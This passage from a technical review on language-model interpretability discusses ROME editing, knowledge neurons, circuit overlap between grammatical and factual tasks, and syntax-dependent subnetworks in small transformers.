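They also used Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but kept the plural verb after "The pilots". Edits to facts were similarly narrow. After an edit that made the model give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

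The narrow effect on "the authors" is better evidence about ROME than about how the model stores agreement. ROME adds a matrix abᵀ, which gives a state x the extra output a(b · x). It sets b to respond to one subject and affect others as little as possible, so even a model that applied a perfect rule would end up with an exception for "the authors".

### Later evidence on neurons and circuits

*Darkness Visible* (2026), a more recent preprint, supports the doubts about knowledge neurons. It repeats Dai and colleagues' search on 20 factual prompts in layer 11 of a language model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 points, so those neurons are very unlikely to have been storing it. The preprint argues that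 the search measures influence rather than storage, because a neuron that routes information can have a large effect without storing that information.

*Darkness Visible* lists neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 among those that recur across facts. Neurons with the same numbers, in the same layer, are among the five that Niu and colleagues found for masculine pronouns in GPT-2. If the two studies used the same model, as the layer size suggests, these neurons are specific neither to facts nor to gender. The plural neuron in BERT is harder to dismiss, because the search never selected it for "this" or "that".

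A few neurons can also carry a signal that is present elsewhere in the model. According to *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a classifier can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only about ten neurons, and small random sets also work, though less well than selected ones. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the weak effects of single neurons. Models often store more facts than they have neurons, so each fact is probably spread over many of them.

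Some individual items seem to have their own neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or place. Suppressing an entity's neurons removed the model's knowledge of it, and activating just one of them often brought up facts about it. The evidence was weaker in the other six models. If suppressing a neuron removed "went" but not "took", that would be similar evidence that irregular verbs are stored individually.

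Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested for a common mechanism using circuits instead of single neurons. They compared tasks about linguistic form, including subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented nouns such as "trult", with tasks that require facts or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

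| Circuits compared | Median overlap in connections | Median performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two tasks about facts or reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. As in Mahale's comparison, a difference in size limits how high it can be. Even if the largest circuit (3.00 per cent of a model's connections on average) contained the whole agreement circuit (0.71 per cent), their overlap would be only about 0.24.

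The last column, in which 1 would mean full performance, is therefore more informative. Circuits for one grammar task recovered a little of the performance on other grammar tasks but almost none on factual tasks, which counts against a single mechanism for grammar and facts. Niu and colleagues may have seen more similarity because they searched only feed-forward layers, and every circuit Hanna and colleagues found included all of these layers. The low figures between grammar tasks are not evidence for storage over rules, since a model could have a separate rule for each task.

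### An accurate subnetwork with more than one method

Even an accurate circuit that depends on grammar may combine a rule with something else. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found this in small transformers trained either to translate English sentences into Japanese or to convert them into logical formulas. Training the models from scratch let the researchers control exactly which structures each model had seen.

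In the 80,000 training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The models then had to handle such phrases after indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). A model that had learned to attach these phrases to any noun should handle both.

Kumon and Yanaka also searched each trained model for a subnetwork that did better. They trained a mask on some of the sentences with new structures. The mask kept about 50 to 70 per cent of the weights in each layer, with their values unchanged, and switched off the rest. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the remaining sentences with new structures.

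| Task and new position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

To find out whether the subnetworks used syntax, the researchers removed syntactic information with a method called LEACE. It changes the hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label better than by always making the same guess. They applied it layer by layer to keep later layers from restoring what it had removed. One set of labels marked where phrases begin and end, and another marked the grammatical relations between words.

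Removing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Removing the grammatical relations did the same for logical formulas but not for translation. The researchers also checked how well the meanings of individual words survived and found only a slight loss.

They then removed only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. If the subnetwork had depended entirely on this structure, it should have failed on sentences with indirect objects. Its accuracy fell, but by much less than when all phrase boundaries were missing. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork combined syntax with a non-compositional method. The non-compositional method seems to have developed first. In translation, accuracy without the syntactic information hardly changed after 200 of the 500 rounds of training, while accuracy with it kept rising.

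Most information about phrases was still present, so the remaining accuracy could instead have come from a layer using it to work out non-linearly which phrase belonged to the indirect object. The mask is also a concern because it was trained on the structures it was supposed to reveal. Kumon and Yanaka rely on earlier evidence that such masks learn little themselves. Training a mask on a network with random weights would show how much it could contribute in this case.

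If this conclusion is right, neither high accuracy nor dependence on syntax is enough to show that a circuit applies a rule. Removing all phrase boundaries could disable both methods, while a narrower removal disables only one. Researchers could test a past-tense circuit the same way, by removing its tense signal and checking which verbs the model still inflects correctly. If the model still produced "walked" after "yesterday" but could not produce the past tense of a rare or invented verb, the circuit would probably contain a stored association as well as a general operation.
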